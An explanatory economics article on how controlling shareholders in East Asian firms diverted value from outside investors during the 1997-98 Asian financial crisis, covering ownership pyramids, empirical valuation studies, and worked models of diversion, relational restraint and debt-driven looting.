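# Insider expropriation during the 1997 Asian financial crisis

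## The 1997-98 crisis and who controlled East Asian firms

The Asian financial crisis was a collapse of currencies, share prices and output that began in Thailand in July 1997 and spread within months to Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea. Most listed firms in these countries had a controlling shareholder, usually a family, and outside shareholders with no real say in how the firm was run. Several economists later argued that the controlling shareholders, or insiders, took more from the outsiders as the outlook worsened.

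### The course of the crisis

Federal Reserve History's *Asian Financial Crisis* describes the countries that suffered most as having been among the most successful economies in the world, with growth above 5 percent a year and often close to 10. Their governments held their currencies steady against the US dollar. Banks and firms borrowed heavily in foreign currency, often for short terms and often without insuring against a devaluation, which was safe only while the exchange rate held. A Thai firm that owed a million dollars needed 24.4 million baht to repay it at the start of July 1997 and 39 million at the end of September 1998, even if its business was no worse.

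Pressure on the baht had built up for months. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Response of Financial Markets in Australia and New Zealand to News* (2001), Thailand announced capital controls on 15 May, suspended 16 troubled finance companies on 27 June and floated the baht on 2 July. According to an International Monetary Fund capital markets report, the currency had lost 14 percent in trading inside Thailand and 19 percent outside it by that evening, partly because indebted Thai firms rushed to buy dollars. Thai share prices rose 8 percent the next day. Investors at first took the float for good news, but changed their minds when they considered its effect on the banks.

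The Philippines let the peso slide on 11 July, Malaysia gave up defending the ringgit a few days later, and Indonesia abandoned its trading band for the rupiah on 14 August. In October the Hong Kong share index lost 23 percent in four days, but the Hong Kong dollar kept its peg. Korea, then the world's eleventh largest economy, held out until 17 November and asked the IMF for help on 21 November. Between 19 November and 24 December, the won lost more than half its dollar value and the Korean share index fell from 498 to 350 (Park 1998, *Investment Book, Financial Bust*).

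The table below draws on exchange rates and output figures from Sharma (2003), in *The Asian financial crisis*. The fall is each currency's loss in dollar value.

| Country | Currency units per dollar, 2 July 1997 | End of September 1998 | Fall in value | Change in real GDP, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2,342 | 10,638 | 78% | −13.7% |
| Philippines | 26.38 | 43.80 | 40% | −0.5% |
| Thailand | 24.40 | 38.99 | 37% | −10.0% |
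| Korea | 886 | 1,370 | 35% | −5.8% |
| Malaysia | 2.57 | 3.80 | 32% | −7.5% |

IMF (2000) staff estimated that output fell in 1998 by 7 percent in Korea and 6 percent in Thailand, though other estimates differ. The IMF provided about $35 billion to Indonesia, Korea and Thailand, and other lenders committed another $85 billion, though not all of it arrived. Markets in Korea and Thailand steadied early in 1998, but share prices there fell to their lowest levels in at least a decade around the end of May. Growth resumed in most crisis countries by late 1998, and the Korean economy grew 10.75 percent in 1999. Indonesia, where President Suharto resigned in May 1998 amid political turmoil, began to grow again only in late 1999.

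### Families, pyramids and business groups

Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), in *The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations*, examined 2,980 firms in nine economies and found that a single shareholder controlled more than two-thirds of them. The managers of these firms tended to be relatives of the controlling shareholder, so the main conflict was between the family and the other shareholders. In the United States and Britain, by contrast, thousands of investors typically share the ownership of a large listed company, and the usual worry is that hired managers will neglect the shareholders' interests.

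Measures of ownership concentration depend on the share of votes that counts as control. In a narrower sample of 1,301 firms, which excludes Japan, banks and regulated utilities, only 4 percent had no shareholder with at least 10 percent of the votes. At a 20 percent threshold, 18 percent of the firms had no controlling shareholder and families controlled three-fifths. At the same threshold, 41 percent of Korean firms had no controlling shareholder, compared with 6 percent in Indonesia and Thailand, and the state controlled about a quarter of firms in Singapore.

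Weak law is the most common explanation for this pattern. Claessens and Fan (2002), in *Corporate Governance in Asia*, a survey of the research, reason that where courts do not reliably enforce contracts, owners have to enforce them themselves, which takes enough votes to act and a large enough stake to make the effort worthwhile. Relatives and affiliated companies also know more about one another than strangers do, which makes it easier to trade within the family's circle. Claessens and Fan consider weak enforcement the most probable cause, but they note that concentrated ownership may also keep enforcement weak, since a few families who own much of a country's industry may have little desire for strong courts.

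A share carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the owner to a portion of the firm's profits, and control rights are the votes the owner commands, directly or through other firms. The two are equal in a simple company, but in a pyramid, a chain of firms each controlling the next, the owner at the top can hold a larger share of a firm's votes than of its profits.

Suppose a family owns 50 percent of firm A, and firm A owns 50 percent of firm B. The family controls B because it decides how A votes its shares in B. If B pays out a profit of 100, A receives 50 and passes on 25 to the family. The family therefore holds 50 percent of the control rights in B but 25 percent of the cash-flow rights (0.5 × 0.5), a gap of 25 percentage points. Suppose instead that the family moves the 100 into its own private company before B can pay it out. The family gains 100 but gives up the 25 it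 would have received, for a net gain of 75. Outside shareholders in B lose 50, and those in A lose 25. If B owned half of a third firm, the family would have the same control over that firm but a right to only 12.5 percent of its profits.

In practice, the stakes in these ownership chains, or pyramids, are often small. Researchers usually measure control by the smallest stake in the chain. If a family owns 11 percent of one firm, which owns 21 percent of another, the family has 11 percent of the control rights in the second firm and a claim on about 2 percent of its cash flow. Families could widen this gap through cross-holdings, in which firms own shares in each other, or more rarely through shares with extra votes. But almost 80 percent of controlling shareholders in Thailand, where the crisis began, used neither pyramids nor cross-holdings.

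Many of these firms belonged to a business group, a set of companies controlled by one family. The large Korean groups, or chaebol, are the best-known case. At the end of 1996 Hyundai had 46 affiliated firms, 16 of them listed on the stock market, and Samsung had 55, 14 of them listed. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, in *Propping and Tunnelling* (2003), describe groups in most countries as combining at least one company that raises money from outside investors with several private ones that have no outside investors, where the family usually keeps some of the valuable assets. Insiders can move money into the private companies, which disclose little. Samsung Life, an unlisted insurer, held shares in the listed Samsung Corporation and was controlled by the same family, so figures from listed firms alone understate how much that family controlled.

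### Expropriation, tunneling and investor protection

Expropriation occurs when those who control a firm take value from its outside investors, legally or illegally. Tunneling is expropriation that moves assets or profits out of the firm to its controlling shareholder. The term comes from the Czech Republic, where people compared the practice to carrying property away through a tunnel. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, list the usual methods: theft, selling assets or goods to the insider too cheaply, excessive pay, and making the firm guarantee the insider's loans. They exclude incompetence, jobs for relatives and unwise investment, which also cost shareholders money. They include share issues that dilute outside investors, but these are better described by the broader term, expropriation, because they raise the insider's stake without moving anything out of the firm.

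Much of this expropriation is lawful, even in rich countries. The Peronnet family controlled a French company of the same name and set up a second company that it owned entirely. The second company borrowed money, built a warehouse, leased it to the first and repaid the loan out of the rent. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that the first company could have built the warehouse itself and kept the benefit. The court ruled for the family because the first company's sales had grown and the lease had a legitimate business purpose. It did not consider whether the rent was fair. Johnson and his co-authors expect that an American or British court would have required the family to show that the rent was what an unrelated landlord would have charged.

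Investor protection means the laws, courts and disclosure rules that deter expropriation. The French case depended on the difference between a duty of care, which lets directors do anything a reasonable business person might do, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids insiders to profit at the shareholders' expense. Disclosure matters as much in practice, because a shareholder who never learns of the lease cannot challenge it. Countries differ widely in these protections, and researchers have used the differences to explain why some countries suffered more than others in 1997-98.

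### How investors valued control before the crisis

If outside shareholders expect expropriation, they should pay less for shares in firms where the insider has much to gain from it. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, tested this on the 1,301 firms mentioned above, which come from Hong Kong, Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. They measured value at the end of 1996 by the market-to-book ratio: the market value of the firm's common shares plus the book value of its debt and preferred stock, divided by the book value of its assets. They then related this ratio to the largest shareholder's rights, allowing for sales growth, investment, age, size, industry and differences between economies. With rights in percentage points, their main estimate is:

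market-to-book ratio = 0.0073 × cash-flow rights − 0.0103 × (control rights − cash-flow rights) + other terms

Firm value rises with the owner's share of the profits (his cash-flow rights) and falls as the gap between his share of the votes and his share of the profits widens. An increase of one standard deviation in cash-flow rights goes with a ratio about 6.4 percent above the average, and an increase of one standard deviation in the gap goes with a ratio about 5.3 percent below it. For the pyramid described earlier, the coefficients imply a ratio 0.44 lower for firm B than for a similar firm in which the family holds its 50 percent directly. That is a large difference against a sample average of about 1.4, but the estimate assumes a linear relationship that the data follow only loosely. Firms with a gap of 11 to 15 points were worth more than firms with a smaller gap, and value declines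 steadily only beyond 15 points. All the variables together explain about 7 percent of the variation in value between firms.

The result survives when Claessens and colleagues treat each business group as a single observation, a useful check because firms in the same group are hardly independent. The gap is associated with lower firm value in all eight economies, but the relationship is statistically significant only in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, and not in Korea, the home of the chaebol. Pyramids, cross-holdings and shares with extra votes are each associated with lower value too, but none of the three effects is individually significant.

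Share prices also cannot show that insiders took anything. *Expropriation of Minority Shareholders in East Asia* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2000), an earlier version of the study, treated the discount as evidence of expropriation and called the risk of expropriation the major conflict of interest in the region's listed firms. The published article more cautiously calls it an important one. It also considers whether the discount arose because families managed their sprawling groups badly, but finds this unlikely because relatives of the owner ran most of the firms and had little reason to mismanage their own property. This argument seems inconclusive, since relatives can manage badly without meaning to.

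Reverse causation is a harder problem, because a firm's value may affect who owns it. Claessens and Fan report a study by Chang of about 400 chaebol firms in which performance explained ownership but not the reverse. Chang argues that controlling families used inside information to buy larger stakes in their most promising affiliates. That would produce the link between cash-flow rights and value even if larger stakes did not make owners behave better.

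### Why researchers turned to the crisis

The 1997 crisis allowed researchers to avoid part of this difficulty. It surprised most investors and officials, and the IMF concedes that it and most other observers failed to foresee it anywhere except in Thailand. Ownership also changes slowly. A family that had long controlled a firm through a chain of companies could not rearrange the chain in the weeks between the fall of the baht and the fall of the firm's share price. Researchers could therefore take the stakes on record at the end of 1996 and ask which firms lost most over the next two years, knowing that losses in 1998 could not have caused shareholdings that already existed in 1996. Later ownership records would be less suitable because the crisis itself changed who owned firms. Carney, Liu and Ngo (2012), in *Responding to Financial Crisis*, trace a rise in state ownership afterwards.

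Even where the crisis came as a surprise, firms with different ownership may have differed in other ways. Firms low in a pyramid may have owed more dollars or worked in industries that the recession hit harder, and a researcher who cannot measure those differences may mistake their effects for the effect of ownership. Thai evidence needs particular caution because months of pressure on the baht gave insiders there some warning.

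By the end of 1996, investors had already marked down the shares of firms with a wide gap between control and cash-flow rights. If they had expected insiders to keep taking the same fraction of the firm's value, those shares should have fallen in the same proportion as others during the crisis. One possible cause of a steeper fall is that insiders expropriate more in bad times. Some evidence for this predates the crisis. In a sample of 5,800 Korean firms that Claessens and Fan also describe, Joh found that profits were lower where control rights exceeded cash-flow rights, and that the shortfall was larger in years of slow economic growth.

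## Why lower expected returns make diversion more attractive

An insider who owns 30 percent of a firm receives 30 cents of every dollar the firm earns. If he takes a dollar out of the firm, he keeps all of it except the cost of taking it. A recession lowers what the firm can earn with that dollar, so he has less reason to leave it there. In *Corporate governance in the Asian financial crisis*, Johnson, Boone and colleagues (2000) offer greater expropriation in bad times as "a possible explanation" for the deeper falls in countries with weak investor protection. Their model has one period and no debt. In *Propping and Tunneling*, a later version of their paper on business groups, Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003) restate this reasoning as the simplest case of a longer model.

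### The insider's choice

The firm starts with funds I, the earnings it has kept from the past. The insider owns a share α of the firm and outside shareholders own the rest. He learns the return R, which is the amount that each unit of invested money brings back: R = 1.2 means a gain of 20 percent and R = 0.8 a loss of 20 percent. He then diverts an amount S to himself and invests what remains. He chooses S to make this sum as large as possible:

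αR(I − S) + S − S²/2k

The term αR(I − S) is the insider's share of what the firm earns on the money he leaves in it, and S is the money he takes. The cost of taking it, S²/2k, includes setting up intermediary companies and running legal risks. Taking twice as much costs four times as much. The parameter k measures how easy it is to divert money and is higher where the law is weaker.

Suppose the insider considers diverting one more unit. He gains 1, gives up αR in future earnings, and pays an extra cost of S/k. He should go on until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when 1 = αR + S/k. Rearranging gives the amount he diverts:

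S = k(1 − αR)

The bracket is his net gain from each unit before the cost of diversion, and it grows as R falls. At R = 0 he loses nothing by diverting money and takes k, the most he would ever take. Friedman and colleagues assume that k is no larger than I, so he never wants more than the firm has. Diversion stops when R reaches 1/α. Friedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a boom could make some owners in emerging markets entirely honest, since their stakes are often large. An owner with an 80 percent stake would stop diverting at a return of 25 percent, but one with a 30 percent stake would need a return of 233 percent.

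The insider in this model knows R before he acts. If he has only a forecast of R and cares about his average payoff, the same formula holds with the expected return in place of R. A loss of confidence in the economy then raises diversion even before any firm's earnings fall.

### How much the surge adds to a fall in value

The table shows what happens in a firm with I = 100 and an insider who owns 30 percent when R falls by a third, from 1.2 to 0.8. It compares a country where diversion is easy (k = 40) with one where it is hard (k = 10). The outsiders' value is 70 percent of what the firm earns on the money left in it.

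| | k = 40, R = 1.2 | k = 40, R = 0.8 | k = 10, R = 1.2 | k = 10, R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion (S) | 25.6 | 30.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Money invested | 74.4 | 69.6 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| Cost of diversion | 8.2 | 11.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Insider's payoff | 44.2 | 35.6 | 38.0 | 26.9 |
| Outsiders' value | 62.5 | 39.0 | 78.6 | 51.7 |

Diversion rises by about 19 percent in both countries, but from a much higher starting level in the country with weaker law. Outsiders there lose 37.6 percent of their value, compared with 34.2 percent in the country with stronger law. Had diversion stayed the same, both groups would have lost 33.3 percent, because each invested unit earned a third less. The increase in diversion therefore adds 4.3 percentage points to outsiders' losses under weaker law and 0.9 under stronger law.

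The direction of the effect is consistent with the theory, but the amplification is modest. In this example, weak law does more harm before the crisis than during it. Even before the crisis, at R = 1.2, the outsiders' value is a fifth lower with k = 40 than with k = 10. The insider loses less than his shareholders. Where diversion is easy, his payoff falls by about 20 percent, because the extra money he takes partly makes up for his lower profits.

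The effect grows with k. For a small change, a 1 percent fall in R lowers the outsiders' value by 1 + αkR/(I − S) percent. At R = 1.2, this is 1.04 percent with k = 10 and 1.19 percent with k = 40. Since k cannot exceed I, the fall is at most 2 percent. In the extreme case of k = 100, the insider takes 64 in good times and 76 in bad, and the outsiders' value falls by 55.6 percent. A loss this large requires a country where an insider would take nearly two-thirds of the firm's funds in a good year.

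### Why an insider with no shares shows no surge

When R falls by one unit, diversion rises by αk, so the size of the increase depends on the insider's ownership share as well as on the law. An insider with full control and no shares (α = 0) takes k whatever the return, because he has no claim on the profits. With k = 40, he takes 40 in both the good year and the bad one. Shareholders are always worst off under this insider, but their loss in the crisis is 33.3 percent, the same percentage as under an insider who takes nothing.

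A larger stake therefore makes the insider take less on average, but it also makes his behaviour depend more on how well the firm is doing. In the earlier example, a family could own 50 percent of a firm directly or control it through a pyramid with a right to only 25 percent of the profits. With k = 40, the direct owner raises diversion from 16 to 24 when R falls from 1.2 to 0.8, while the family in the pyramid raises it from 28 to 32. The pyramid firm loses more money to its insider at both values of R, but its shares fall by less, 37.0 percent compared with 39.7 percent for the directly owned firm.

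In the one-period model, a smaller cash-flow stake on its own makes a firm's shares fall less in the crisis, which complicates a common reading of it. *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, a study of more than 800 East Asian firms, treats the crisis as a shock that raised the incentive to expropriate, and argues that insiders whose control rights far exceeded their cash-flow rights had both the motive and the ability to do so. This reading can still be right if pyramids also make diversion easier, which Friedman and colleagues presume because moving resources between linked firms costs less. In the example, k, which is higher when diversion is easier, would have to be above about 57 in the pyramid, instead of 40, for its shares to fall further than those of the directly owned firm. A finding that pyramid firms fell further would therefore support the model only together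 with this assumption about k.

### From share prices to the currency

An expected rise in diversion lowers share prices at once, but it need not affect the currency. If one foreign fund sells its Thai shares to another, no money leaves Thailand. The currency comes under pressure when foreigners as a group withdraw their money, either by selling shares to local buyers and changing the proceeds into dollars or by refusing to renew loans. The central bank must then sell its dollar reserves, raise interest rates or let the currency fall.

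*Firm Value in Crisis* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Stepanov, 2012) describes how a fall in returns can cut off outside money. In its model, the insider has to sell new shares to pay for a project, and can afterwards divert the proceeds at a cost proportional to what he takes. If this cost is 85 percent, he keeps 15 cents of each dollar he diverts, so he has no reason to divert as long as he owns at least 15 percent of the firm. If he starts with 30 percent, he can double the number of shares before his stake falls to 15 percent. The new investors then own half the firm, so they will pay at most half of what the project is expected to return. When that return drops from 1.2 to 0.8, the most he can raise drops from 0.6 to 0.4. He then can't finance a project that costs 0.5, even though it is still worth carrying out at a return of 0.8.

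In this example, the possibility of diversion drives investors away even though no insider diverts anything before or after the shock. A withdrawal of capital therefore cannot by itself show that insiders took more. *Fire-Sale FDI* starts from a similar limit on what managers can credibly promise to portfolio investors, who own shares without control. Buyers who take control of the firm escape this limit, which the paper uses to explain why foreigners often buy whole companies in a crisis while other foreign money is leaving. If fear of insiders drove the outflow, purchases of control should have held up better than purchases of small stakes. But low prices alone could also attract buyers seeking control.

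A falling currency can also increase diversion. After the devaluation, a Thai firm that owed dollars but earned baht had less left for shareholders, so its owner had less reason to keep money in it. More diversion would then drive away more capital and weaken the currency further. Exporters faced the opposite change, because their dollar income was now worth more in baht. This loop would be stronger in countries where more firms owed dollars without earning them, so simply comparing investor protection with currency falls could confuse the effects of weak protection with those of dollar debt.

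### What the surge depends on

The insider in the model diverts money before the firm invests it. *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2002) uses a similar model in which he diverts it afterwards, out of profits, at a cost that grows in proportion to those profits. Once the profits are in, a unit is worth 1 to him if he takes it and α if he pays it out, however bad the year was. He takes the same fraction of profits at any R, so the outsiders' value falls in proportion to returns. Both models imply that firms are worth more where the law is stronger and where the insider owns more. La Porta and colleagues find this pattern among 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies, but because both models predict it, the finding does not show whether diversion rises in a crisis.

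The more realistic timing depends on how insiders divert the money. A loan to the family's private company or a below-market sale of the firm's land removes money before the firm can use it, whereas an inflated bonus may come out of profits already earned. Friedman and colleagues defend the earlier timing by arguing that later diversion is harder to hide, since outsiders can estimate a firm's revenue by counting its products or customers.

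Share prices could also fall steeply without any increase in diversion. Suppose the insider's cost of diversion depends only on the amount he takes, as in the formula S²/2k. With α = 0.3 and k = 40, he takes 28 whether profits are 120 or 80. Because 28 is a larger share of the lower profits, the outsiders lose 43.5 percent of their value when profits fall from 120 to 80, which is more than in the main example. A steep fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence that insiders took more money, even if it is good evidence that outsiders expected to be left with less.

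The model also holds k constant, which is a strong assumption for a crisis. Courts and regulators dealing with hundreds of failing firms may miss diversion they would usually catch. If k rose from 40 to 50 as R fell, diversion would reach 38 and the outsiders would lose 44.4 percent, so a moderate weakening of enforcement would matter more than the incentive effect of lower returns. Closer scrutiny by creditors and foreign lenders would lower k, and a fall to about 34 would cancel the surge.

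The basic model assumes that a diverted unit is worth exactly 1 to the insider in both good and bad times. If it is instead worth v, he diverts k(v − αR). If he reinvests the money in another local business, v probably falls too, and a drop from 1 to 0.88 would keep diversion at 25.6. If he moved the money into dollars before the devaluation, v rises in local terms, and at v = 1.2 he would divert 38.4. An owner with a foreign bank account therefore had a stronger motive to divert than one without. The incentive depends on the return inside the firm relative to the return the insider can get elsewhere, so a recession that hits everything he could own changes it less than the basic model suggests.

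The example also assumes that the firm cannot keep its cash. At R = 0.8, investing loses a fifth of the money, and all shareholders would prefer to leave it in the bank. If the firm could do so without loss, a unit left in the firm would never be worth less than α to the insider. With k = 40, diversion would then stop rising at 28, which would halve the surge in the example. The full surge occurs only if the firm is locked into poor investments or its cash is also losing value.

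Friedman and colleagues assume that outsiders never see the return, R. In the weak-law example, the firm's revenue in the bad year is 55.7. Outsiders who know that the firm began with 100 could attribute this to a return of 0.8 and diversion of 30.4, or to a return of 1.2 and diversion of 53.6. They could tell which was true only if they also knew the insider's stake and how easily he could divert. A low return is more believable in a general slump, so a recession may make diversion harder to detect as well as more attractive. The model leaves this out because its cost of diversion does not depend on what outsiders suspect.

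The model has only one period, so the insider leaves money in the firm only because he owns part of what it will earn in that period. The formula S = k(1 − αR) includes no later fundraising, reputation or punishment by investors. La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Governance*, summarise the argument of Johnson and colleagues differently. In their account, which is plausible but is not what the formula describes, insiders treat investors well while prospects are good because they want to raise more money later, and stop doing so when prospects worsen.

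In the one-period model, a small decline in the return R causes a small increase in diversion, which reverses when returns recover. Diversion reaches k only if invested money becomes worthless. By contrast, the February 2003 draft *Propping and Tunnelling* concludes that a shock to expected earnings could lead to the complete expropriation of outside investors where legal institutions are weak. Diversion can jump this suddenly only if the insider has something to lose all at once, such as a firm that will go bankrupt if it misses a debt payment, or future profits that depend on the firm's survival.

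## How future gains restrain insiders, and when a shock removes the restraint

An insider who strips a firm this year gives up its future dividends and later chances to divert money. He also loses investors who might have funded his next project. If all this is worth more to him than what he could take now, he leaves the money alone even where no court would punish him. Adding this restraint to the one-period rule, S = k(1 − αR), makes the effect of a crisis less certain, because a crisis can reduce both what he could take and what he would lose by taking it.

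### The condition for holding back

Economists use the term relational contract for an informal agreement that only the value of future dealings enforces. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, study a buyer who promises a supplier a bonus for good work. Both can see whether the work was good, but neither could prove it in court, so the buyer can take the goods and refuse to pay. He pays only if the bonus costs him no more than he would lose once the supplier stopped trusting him. For an insider, the same reasoning gives this condition:

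T ≤ (H − F)/r

T is the extra amount the insider gains by taking money today. H is what he expects to receive each year, starting next year, if investors keep trusting him, and F is what he would receive each year after losing their trust. Dividing by the interest rate r turns a yearly sum into its value today. When the fallback F is zero, the right-hand side is his continuation value.

Suppose an insider can gain 80 by taking money now, or expect 10 a year if he doesn't. At an interest rate of 10 percent and with no fallback, those future gains are worth 100 to him today, so he holds back. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

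| Situation | Gain from taking now | Value of continuing | Does he take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 80 | 100 | No |
| Income halves next year, then recovers | 80 | 95.5 | No |
| Income halves for good | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| Income halves for good, and so does what he can take | 40 | 50 | No |
| One-year boom that adds half to what he can take | 120 | 100 | Yes |

A single bad year barely weakens the restraint on insiders, because most of the value of continuing lies in later years. A lasting fall of the same size removes the restraint unless the gain from taking also drops, in this case by at least 37.5 percent. That gain may not drop at the same time, because news can cut the value of a firm's future in a day while its cash and equipment are still there to take. If the firm's wealth consists of shares or property, the value of its future and the gain from taking would fall together.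 On this reasoning, the risk of expropriation is highest soon after the outlook worsens, before the assets have lost their value or creditors have reached them.

The restraint can also fail when nothing has happened to the firm. If r rises to 15 percent, 10 a year is worth only 67, and the insider takes the 80. This could happen when a central bank raises interest rates to defend its currency, or when anything makes the insider doubt he will still control the firm in a few years. A good fallback also weakens the restraint. If he could make 4 a year elsewhere after cheating his investors, he would lose only 60 and would take the 80 even in normal times. Baker and colleagues find the same in their model, where a mediocre alternative can rule out a better relationship because someone who breaks a promise has less to lose. But a national crisis usually damages the alternatives too, and if H and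 F fall by the same amount, the insider has as much reason to behave as before.

Baker and colleagues compare the sum of the two parties' temptations with what the relationship is worth to both, a shortcut they trace to MacLeod and Malcomson and to Levin. It works because a fixed payment at the start of each period can move gains from the party with plenty to spare to the party who is tempted. Scattered shareholders have no practical way to make such a payment to a controlling family. In a listed firm, the relationship must therefore be worth enough to the insider to outweigh the insider's own temptation, however much it is worth to everyone else.

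Outside shareholders can guard against cheating by limiting how much they invest in a firm. *The Case of the Errant Executive* (2005) models repeated dealings between a firm's insiders and its outside shareholders, who cap their total stake in any one firm. If they invest up to the cap in good times, the insiders are only just willing to behave, and even a small loss of future value could lead them to cheat.

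### Whether temptation peaks in booms

The one-year boom in the table leads to cheating without any bad news. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that cheating usually arises this way among firms that keep prices high by tacit agreement. Each firm could gain by undercutting the others, but it would start a price war and lose its later profits.

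Suppose three such firms earn 10 each. One of them can cut its price slightly, capture the whole market and earn 30, a gain of 20. If a price war would cost it 25 in future profits, it does not cheat. In a boom the firms earn 15 each and the gain from cheating rises to 30, so the threat of losing 25 no longer deters them. No firm actually cheats in this model, because they all foresee the temptation and settle for a lower price that earns them only 12.5 each, which brings the gain from cheating back down to 25.

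The result depends on the assumption, set out in detail in the earlier working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), that demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next. A boom therefore raises the gain from cheating but not the future profits a cheater would lose. If the same held for insiders, they would be most tempted to steal when their firms were full of cash, and less tempted in a slump.

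Real slumps tend to last, however. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, model demand as a cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in recessions, because a price war then destroys profits that were going to be low anyway. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains this by comparing two moments with the same level of demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling. The gain from cheating is the same at both, but the loss is smaller when demand is falling, because profits over the next few years, which count most, will be lower.

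In both models, firms are most tempted when the present is good compared with the future. Fabra notes that firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model also expect demand to fall after an exceptionally good year, since the next year will probably be ordinary. Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, reach a similar conclusion for markets that alternate between fast and slow growth. The highest prices that firms can sustain may be lower in bad times if one period of slow growth tends to follow another, but may be higher if slow growth tends to give way to fast growth.

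In East Asia, then, insiders' expectations matter more than the depth of the recession. In most countries the slump was short, and growth returned in 1999. An insider who foresaw this in the spring of 1998 had little reason to give up his firm's future profits by diverting its money, however bad current earnings were, while one who expected a decade of stagnation had a strong reason to divert. No one recorded what insiders expected, so a researcher who finds more diversion in 1998 cannot tell directly whether the loss of future value caused it.

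The result used to answer the boom argument can reverse when Fabra gives the firms limited capacity. A price war in a boom then does little harm, because the rivals cannot supply the whole market and even a firm being punished sells at a good price. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, find the same reversal when capacity is expensive enough to build. The equivalent for an insider is a fallback that improves in good times. A family that cheats its shareholders can probably find other business in a boom but may find none in a slump.

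Evidence on prices does not settle which effect is stronger. Rotemberg and Saloner's working paper cites price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both when demand was high, and cement prices, which tended to move against the business cycle. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* (Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen, 1986) found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions across a range of manufacturing industries, although prices moved against the cycle more in high-margin industries than elsewhere. By contrast, Gallet and Euzent's *The Business Cycle And Competition In The U.S. Brewing Industry* found that American brewers competed harder when demand had dropped sharply and when they expected lower profits. I am not confident that any of these results apply to insiders, who take existing assets rather than win customers by undercutting rivals.

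Studies of other business relationships give the idea of lost future value somewhat better support. Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2016), in *The Value of Relational Adaptation in Outsourcing*, studied American airlines that pay regional carriers to fly some of their routes. Bad weather forces frequent schedule changes, so goodwill between the partners is worth more in networks with worse weather. Routes in those networks were more likely to survive after the 2008 financial crisis. The published version, *Relationships Under Stress* (2022), treats the shock as permanent, the kind that should matter. But a route closure is not evidence that either partner cheated, because either could have ended the relationship honestly.

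Renegotiation may not preserve the insider's loyalty after a bad shock, even if outside shareholders can offer him a larger share of the firm. In *Contractual Fragility, Job Destruction, and Business Cycles*, Ramey and Watson (1997) model employment and show that bad shocks can destroy relationships even when worker and employer can renegotiate wages without limit. Den Haan and Sedlacek (2014) explain that each side needs to expect enough from the relationship to make an effort, and when total revenue falls too low, no way of dividing it gives both sides enough. The job then disappears, although keeping it would have been better for both.

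Doubt about the future can do some of this damage before any revenue is lost. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) describes how workers at Eastman Kodak grew anxious about constant restructuring and a possible takeover. Informal promises no longer reassured them, so the company had to put severance pay and other benefits into a formal plan. Investors in a country with weak courts could not rely on the same remedy, because a formal promise there was worth little more than an informal one.

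### Debt and the sudden switch to looting

Friedman and colleagues combine the one-period rule with a future that the insider can lose all at once. The firm owes a fixed payment D in every period. If its earnings, R(I − S), fall short of D, it goes bankrupt and the insider gets nothing more from it. He chooses S to maximise

α × max[0, R(I − S) − D] + S − S²/2k + continuation value, if the firm survives

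Any of three choices can be best for the insider. He can follow the one-period rule, if that leaves enough to pay the debt. He can take less than that, S = I − D/R, so that the firm earns exactly what it owes. Or he can loot, taking k, the most he would ever want, and letting the firm fail.

Suppose the firm from the earlier examples, with I = 100, α = 0.3 and k = 40, owes D = 60. Looting gives the insider 40 at a cost of 20, a net gain of 20. If he has no future in the firm, looting becomes his best choice once R falls below about 0.92. At that return, if he took only 29, the firm could still pay its debt and have 5 left over. His share of the 5 would be only 1.5, slightly less than the extra net gain from taking 40, so he loots and the firm fails.

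Now give him a continuation value of 5.

| Return R | One-period rule, no debt | Debt of 60, no future | Debt of 60, continuation value of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 1.00 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.90 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 29.2 |
| 0.85 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| 0.80 | 30.4 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.76 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 21.1 |
| 0.70 | 31.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Above R ≈ 0.85, the debt does not affect how much this insider diverts. Below that point, the firm could not pay its debt if he followed the one-period rule, so he takes less to keep it solvent. His diversion, S, falls from about 30 to 20 as R drops to 0.75, then jumps to 40 because of the repeated-game condition. Keeping the firm solvent lowers his current payoff by (k − S)²/2k compared with looting. At S = 20 this loss is exactly 5, which equals the value to him of the firm's future.

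At R = 0.8 the insider takes 25 if he has this future and 40 if he does not. The return is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the loss of expected future gains. When he takes 25, the firm earns exactly 60 and owes all of it to creditors, so his restraint does nothing for outside shareholders in the current period. The creditors receive 60 instead of the 48 the firm would earn if he looted it. Shareholders benefit later, if the firm recovers.

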